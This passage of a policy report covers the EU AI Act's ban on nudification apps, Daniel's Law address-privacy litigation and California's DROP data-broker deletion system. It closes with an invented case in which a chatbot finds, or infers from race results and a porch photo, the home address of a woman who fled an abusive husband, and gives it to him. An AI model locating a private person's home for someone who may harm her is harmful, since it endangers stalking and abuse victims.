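The second ban concerns harm to a single person much more directly. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

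The ban also covers AI systems that aren't sold for this purpose. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers can't put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. What counts as adequate is still unsettled, because the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

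The AI Act's obligations on users do not apply to individuals who use a system for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes. The Act may therefore not cover someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. That person would have to answer under national criminal law, while the Act deals with the company that supplied the tool.

#### A precedent for other abilities

The nudification ban shows that lawmakers will restrict an AI capability because of what it does to one depicted person. One identifiable person's lack of consent is enough, with no need to count deaths or estimate economic damage as the frontier safety frameworks do. Providers must take precautions before anyone complains. The ban would support an argument for a similar rule on using AI to find people.

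The consent test would work badly here, because it would also block process servers, reporters and adoptees. The requirement for safeguards before release is better to copy. A law could require providers to withhold private home addresses by default, except from verified professionals, and to test how easily users can get around that restriction.

American lawmakers have less room to legislate. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. It does not cover the tools used to make the fakes. Minnesota's law targets the technology itself, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, call nudification apps harmful but consider the Minnesota law far too broad. If a state can lose a free-speech case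 over sexual fakes, it will have an even harder time defending a ban on AI systems that report true facts.

### Home addresses at the source

Some laws try to keep people's home addresses from circulating. The best-known American example is New Jersey's Daniel's Law, passed after a disgruntled lawyer found a federal judge's address on people-search sites and killed her son at her home in 2020. The law lets police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families ask businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

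A business has ten days to comply. Atlas Data Privacy charges a fee to find the businesses and send the notices, and its subscribers assign it their right to sue, according to court documents published by New Jersey Courts. About 19,000 people have subscribed. Atlas and several individuals have sued many companies that allegedly ignored the notices.

The companies reply that an address is a fact, and that the First Amendment protects those who publish it. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Protecting judges likely qualifies as a compelling interest, so these cases largely depend on how narrowly legislators wrote the law.

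West Virginia's version failed that test. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit struck it down on October 27, 2026, upholding a ruling from the previous year (Smalley, *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure*, 2026). Officials could sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. According to Troutman's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025), the law also didn't require the company to know it was doing wrong. A broker could therefore owe damages for an address it didn't know belonged to a judge.

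Reporters also objected to the law because it had no exemption for journalism, according to *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), a case summary from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A newspaper might have risked a lawsuit by checking whether an official lived in the district they served.

The notice requirement makes New Jersey's law easier to defend, because a company that has had a written request for ten days can't plausibly say it didn't know. But in August 2026 the state's supreme court held that people seeking actual damages don't have to prove any mental state (Clark Hill, *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement*, 2026). The case then returned to the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which will decide whether the law is constitutional and hadn't ruled as of late October. First Amendment experts quoted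 in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* said the state ruling had probably doomed the law. That may be too pessimistic, given the notice requirement and an April ruling in which a federal trial court upheld the law as applied to political fundraising firms.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) urged the Third Circuit to uphold the law and to recognize that not all data protection laws are unconstitutional.

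The requirements that make these laws easier to defend in court also make them slower. If a company doesn't have to act until it receives a notice, the target must find every company that has her address and then wait ten days, and a stalker can look it up in the meantime. Daniel's Law also doesn't cover a nurse or a schoolteacher with a violent former husband. Most US states run address confidentiality programs, which give abuse survivors a substitute address for many official records, but these work best for people who enroll before their new address gets out.

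#### One request to every broker

Any California resident can use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026 and sends one free deletion request to every data broker registered with the state. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), there are more than 600 registered brokers, and the request repeats every 45 days. The repetition matters because a broker that deletes a record can easily buy it again.

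California has required data brokers to process deletion requests since August 1. The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, confirmed in October that they were doing so. By July, more than 300,000 Californians, less than 1% of the state's population, were due to have data deleted, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026).

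DROP, California's system for requesting deletion from data brokers, may not remove the information a stalking victim most needs deleted, such as a home address. The state's privacy law generally doesn't count information from public government records as personal information, so a broker may be able to keep an address it copied from a property record. DROP also doesn't cover a relative's Facebook page or a broker that never registered.

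Other states are moving in the same direction more slowly. A separate data broker law took effect in New Jersey in June 2026, but regulators have postponed registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

Sherman argues that AI companies will keep lobbying for the same freedom that lets brokers digitize public records, because their business depends on scraping whatever they can call publicly available. He expects them to improve their chatbots' answers about addresses sooner than they change their lobbying position.

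### One search and three chances to stop it

The following case is invented. A woman in California leaves a violent husband in February 2026 and moves to a town he has never heard of. Her new address enters a county record, and a broker copies it. In November he asks a chatbot where she lives. It finds the broker's listing, and he goes to her home that evening.

| Who the law holds to account | Before he gets the address | After he arrives |
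|---|---|---|
| The husband | A restraining order might deter him, but the search itself is probably legal | Police can arrest him if he violates the order or threatens her |
| The chatbot company | A duty of care could have led it to withhold private home addresses | She could sue, if she learns where he got the address |
| The broker | A deletion request could have removed the listing, unless it came from an exempt public record | A request removes the listing for the next person who looks |

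Even if her address weren't exempt, she might have had to wait months for its deletion. If she had filed a request in March, brokers wouldn't have had to start processing it until August 1, and their status updates could have taken up to 90 days to appear, according to the State of California's *Check DROP status*. She might not have known until the end of October whether the listing was gone.

Now suppose the broker did delete it. The husband gives the chatbot a running club's race results and a photo her sister posted of the new porch, and the chatbot works out the street. The broker has nothing left to delete, and neither the sister nor the club did anything unlawful. Only a rule for the chatbot company would have stopped this search.

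If he runs a model on his own computer instead, no company sees the question. Deleting the listing would still have helped by removing the address, but it couldn't have stopped him from using the photo. The criminal law applies to him in all these cases, but usually after she already has reason to be afraid.

In this case, rules for sources help her most when her address is in a listing. If the address has to be inferred, rules for providers help most, but that is where American law is least settled. If she lived in Lyon, the chatbot company would owe her duties under the GDPR from the start, but she would still have to find out that he had asked.
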